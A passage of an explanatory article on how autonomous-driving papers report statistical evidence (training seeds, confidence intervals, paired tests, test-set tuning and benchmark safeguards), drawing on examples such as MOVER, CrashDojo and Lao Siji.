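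The gain also depends on which version of BridgeDrive-LEAD serves as the baseline. *MOVER* reports an average 1.17 points above the team's single run of the unmodified model, 0.94 above the control with extra training, 0.60 above the control with equal weights, and only 0.18 above the published score of 96.34 ± 0.55, and it gives all of these baseline scores. The 0.60 is the fairest estimate of what the learned weights add, because the equal-weights control is otherwise identical. But both controls score below the published model, so the add-on may partly be making up for a weaker training setup.

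The paper gives four confidence intervals for closed-loop results, comparing MOVER with two controls on two measures. Only one interval excludes zero. In that comparison, MOVER succeeded on 3, 3 and 5 more routes than the control with extra training, an average gain of 1.67 percentage points (0.37 to 2.97). The p-value is about 0.03, which would not be significant after correcting for four comparisons, and the researchers don't base a claim on it.

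### What single values can support

The same paper is less thorough on nuScenes, where the team trained each version only once. It checked the planned paths for collisions one, two and three seconds ahead at 5,119 recorded moments, which makes 15,357 checks. Some versions also had two extra training losses, one for position and one for clearance from other road users. The numbers of collisions were:

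| | Without the extra losses | With the extra losses |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 31 | 29 |
| Learned weights | 23 | 18 |

The full model had 18 collisions, 38% fewer than the 29 of the equal-weights version with the same losses, but the p-value for this difference is 0.14. For 18 against 31, it is 0.09. The evidence is weaker than these p-values suggest, because one bad path can count as a collision at two or three of the time points. The researchers therefore treat the collision results as showing only a direction. The abstract makes a stronger claim, leading with a fall from 0.23% to 0.12% relative to the published result of ResWorld, the model the researchers built on. That comparison includes the effects of several changes at once.

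*MOVER* reports that learned weights reduced L2 error, averaged over all six predicted positions, by 38.6 millimetres, with a 95% interval from 30.4 to 46.9. The team calculated the interval by resampling the 150 validation scenes, so it leaves out the variation from retraining. The size of the reduction also depends on the extra losses. On UniAD's version of the measure, the reduction was 76 millimetres with the losses and 14 without them. The researchers use the smaller figure as their conservative estimate.

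Well-known results are often reported with less information. Jia and colleagues' Bench2Drive results, which many later papers reprint, give one driving score and one success rate per model, with no measure of spread. UniAD leads VAD by 45.81 to 42.35 in driving score and by 36 to 33 in successful routes. If single runs have a standard deviation of 1 to 2 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 1.4 to 2.8, so UniAD's 3.5-point lead leaves the order uncertain. TCP-traj scores 59.90 and succeeds on 66 routes, and its 14-point lead over UniAD is too large for an unlucky run to explain. The table therefore supports the claim that this TCP-traj checkpoint outscores this UniAD checkpoint under Bench2Drive's default harness, but it can't show how much of the lead would remain if TCP-traj were retrained, or which part of the system produced it.

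Some papers report the spread for their own models but not for the models they compare against. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of 1,000 traffic scenes with a lot of interaction between vehicles. With IDM cars as traffic, its hybrid of a rule-based planner and a reinforcement-learning model scores 57.1 ± 3.4 over three training seeds. PDM-Closed scores 24.1 and SMART scores 28.1, both without a ±. That is reasonable for PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that isn't trained, but SMART is a learned model, and retraining would change its score.

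The missing spread hardly matters for a 29-point gap, but it would matter for a gap of three or four points. Even with a full set of seeds, it can be unclear which model is better. In the most cautious traffic, for example, Distelzweig and colleagues report scores of 39.1 ± 4.7 for the hybrid and 40.1 ± 2.6 for the reinforcement-learning model on its own.

### What the seeds and pairs refer to

Khanzada and Kwon trained their models in two CARLA towns and tested them in two others. They used five training seeds per method, and each trained model made 60 drives in each test town. They calculated a success rate for each trained model and based their intervals on the five rates. They chose checkpoints by success in the training towns, so the test towns had no influence on that choice.

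| Town | Baseline | Gain in success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town03 | Image augmentation | 7.1 points | 2.6 to 11.6 |
| Town03 | Town-adversarial training | 8.3 points | 6.8 to 9.8 |
| Town04 | Image augmentation | 5.6 points | 4.5 to 6.7 |
| Town04 | Town-adversarial training | 3.1 points | 1.3 to 4.9 |

Khanzada and Kwon call their p-values descriptive because they had only five seeds and made several comparisons. They could have made a stronger claim, since all four gains would remain significant after Holm's correction.

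In Town03, the success rates of the new method and of town-adversarial training have standard deviations of 4.9 and 3.9 points across seeds, but the difference between them has a standard deviation of only 1.2 points. This implies a correlation of about 0.99 between the two methods' success rates across seeds. In Tetteh and Fleming's MetaDrive experiment, the corresponding correlation was about −0.3. One possible explanation for the high correlation in Town03 is that each seed also fixed which of the town's six routes the models drove most often. A seed that favoured easy routes would then have raised both scores, and pairing the results by seed would have removed more of the variation due to route selection than of the variation due to training.

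The reported averages also can't all be simple shares of the total number of drives. Five seeds with 60 drives each make 300 drives, so the 29.5% success rate for image augmentation in Town03 would mean 88.5 successes. Neither problem shows that the gains are wrong, but the success count for each seed would let readers check them.

With only a mean and a standard deviation, readers can still work out something about the individual seeds. Jing, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *CrashDojo*, compare programs that steer simulated vehicles into conflict with the car under test, so a higher collision rate means a more effective program. In a study of the program's components, they used three seeds and asked whether a difference must hold on every one. For $n$ values with mean $\bar x$ and standard deviation $s$, no single value can be further from the mean than

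$$|x_i-\bar x| \le \frac{n-1}{\sqrt n}\,s$$

With three seeds, no result can be more than 1.155 sample standard deviations from the mean. Against one planner, the full program caused a collision with the chosen vehicle in 23.0 ± 1.0% of drives, compared with 17.3 ± 2.1% for a version with generic guidance. The means are 5.7 points apart and the largest possible deviations add up to 3.6 points, so the full program's lowest rate was still higher than the other version's highest. Allowing for rounding, Jing and colleagues put the smallest possible gap between those two rates at 1.9 points. Against another planner, the rates were 14.7 ± 2.9% and 14.0 ± 3.6%, too close for this check to establish which version caused more collisions.

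The same check works on any table that gives the number of seeds and a standard deviation. For MOVER and its equal-weights control, the limits add up to 1.21 points, twice the gain. The scores do overlap, since MOVER's worst seed (95.83) is below the control's best (96.25). But even passing the check is only moderate evidence that one method is better. If two methods were equally good, all three seeds of the first would beat all three seeds of the second one time in 20, and the reverse would be just as likely.

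CrashDojo's main comparison covers 4,000 simulated drives but uses only one seed, and the paper gives total collisions without showing which scenes they came from. In nuPlan scenes with Diffusion Planner, CrashDojo caused collisions in 55 of 100 scenes and a rival program, SAFE-SIM, in 60. If the 55 were all among the 60, the outcomes would differ in five scenes, and p would be 0.06. If the two sets overlapped as little as possible, the outcomes would differ in 85 scenes, and p would be about 0.66. Jing and colleagues point out that the totals alone can't give a paired interval.

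Totals can sometimes be enough to test a difference. With another planner, STRIVE, the counts were 59 and 38, and even the least favourable overlap gives p = 0.04. But this is the largest difference among ten combinations of planner and dataset, so it wouldn't be significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The averages also combine opposite results. CrashDojo's lead of 4.7 points with rule-based planners on nuPlan comes from 21 more collisions with STRIVE, seven fewer with PDM-Closed and no difference with IDM.

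You et al. pair two runs of the same model that differ only in the instruction, so this pairing doesn't compare two models. To claim that one model follows instructions better than another, a team would also have to compare the two models' results scene by scene.

A paper can describe its statistical methods well and still leave out the statistics. Mallak and Maalouf study how driving models cope with new conditions, such as night or snow. They describe running 100 drives per condition, comparing matched drives using paired tests with Holm's correction, and reporting results as mean ± standard deviation. But their results are single percentages without standard deviations or p-values, and they don't state the number of seeds. The largest effects are still persuasive. A small network that receives image features from large pretrained models averages 84.0% to 88.5% in new conditions, compared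 with 57.2% for a network of the same type without those features.

One of their headline gains has a more basic problem, because it combines the effect of more data with the effect of season. The abstract reports an improvement of 11.8 points from increasing the training data from five recorded drives to 14, but the five drives were from spring and the 14 were from summer. A model trained on five summer drives scored 52.4%, against 57.2% with 14, so the gain within the same season is only 4.8 points. Using the correct test would not have revealed this problem, because the difference in scores is real even though more data accounts for only part of it.

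### Choosing a model on the test scenes

Most papers don't state how often the team looked at the test results while developing its model. Gao, Liu and colleagues are unusually open about this in *Lao Siji* (2026). They adapted openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, to follow routes through cities and came third in NVIDIA's 2026 AlpaSim challenge. AlpaSim is a closed-loop simulator that renders scenes reconstructed from real drives.

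Gao and colleagues did not train on their 433 local test scenes, but they used them to choose the training recipe, the rules that control the car's speed and the seed they submitted to the challenge. They therefore call these scenes their development set. Lao Siji's average score on them, 0.907 out of 1, is probably somewhat too high, because the team kept the choices that worked best on those scenes.

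The team rebuilt the model from openpilot's original weights with three new final seeds, and the average score was within 0.004 of the submitted model's, so a lucky seed probably doesn't explain the result. The recipe could still suit the 433 scenes better than others, which only new scenes can test. The challenge's private leaderboard used new scenes, so the submitted model's third place there is better evidence of its ability than the local score.

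Gao and colleagues also set a threshold for the differences they would interpret. From 34 tests of development checkpoints, they estimated a standard deviation of 0.009 in scores between training seeds. They count a difference as resolved if it exceeds 0.020 with three seeds or 0.034 with one. Six of the twelve changes they made to the final training or the speed rules exceeded the threshold. For instance, removing the examples that teach the car to correct its own errors lowered the score by 0.117. The other six changes fell within the threshold, including the removal of another group of training examples, which lowered the score by 0.008. The team kept those components but does not claim that they help.

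The strongest baseline, py123d_garage, is a TransFuser model that the challenge organisers had also trained in the simulator. Lao Siji leads it by 0.133, with an interval from 0.095 to 0.172. When Gao and colleagues switched off a rule that slows the car for the vehicle ahead, the two scores were 0.763 and 0.756. The rule needs an estimate that openpilot provides and py123d_garage doesn't, so they attribute the lead to the complete system. They also warn that the other baselines had never been trained in the simulator, so their low scores partly reflect unfamiliar images.

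### How common is good reporting?

These papers can't show what is normal in the field, and there seems to be no systematic count of how often driving papers report training seeds, confidence intervals or significance tests. The nearest equivalent is Arkhangelskiy's survey, which covers only 13 papers, on physical robots rather than simulation. The carla_garage developers say that single-seed evaluation has returned, but their guide gives no count, so this is an informed impression.

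### Checklists, hidden tests and released code

Conferences and benchmark organisers have introduced several safeguards, and each catches different faults:

| Fault | Checklist | Hidden test | Released code and trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No measure of spread | yes, if reviewers insist | no | others can measure variation between runs |
| Too much tuning on public test scenes | only if the team admits it | yes | no |
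| An unusually good training seed | partly, by asking for the number of seeds | no | only if others retrain the model |
| A weak or misquoted baseline | no | no | partly, if others rerun it |
| A system that differs from its description | no | no | yes |
| A fault in the scoring code | no | no | yes, if the scoring code is public and someone looks |

Authors submitting to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS complete a checklist, on which they state whether the paper reports error bars or other information on statistical significance. Under the guidelines, they should also state what variation the error bars capture. This should make an undefined ± less common. But authors may answer "no" and explain why, and a "yes" doesn't show that the analysis is right. A team could truthfully tick the box for describing paired tests without reporting any of the results. Checklists in survey papers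 have even less force, because nobody has to fill them in.

A hidden test server protects against tuning on the test scenes, as long as teams can't submit repeatedly and keep the best score. It gives a fair score for one checkpoint but can't show whether retraining would produce another as good. The server also has no access to the training data, and a score alone can't reveal whether that data overlaps with the test. Gao and colleagues disclose that part of their training used the same recordings as 68 of the 100 routes in Odyssey, another benchmark they report.

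NAVSIM requires leaderboard teams to release their code and trained models. This addresses the mismatch between papers and submissions that affected the first CARLA leaderboard, and it also allows better comparisons. Because the trained py123d_garage model and its result for each scene were public, Gao and colleagues could check their test setup against them. Their average differed from the published one by only 0.014, and they could then compare that model with their own scene by scene. They could not do this for the three methods most similar to theirs, because runnable code and weights were not available when they submitted their paper. They plan to release their own code only after peer review.

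Anyone with a simulator can rerun a trained model, but checking the effect of the training seed requires the training code, the data and enough computing power to retrain it. For Lao Siji, the whole process takes about 36 GPU-hours, so a university group could repeat it with ten seeds. That isn't realistic for a model that takes as much computing power to train as PARA-Drive, even with published code.
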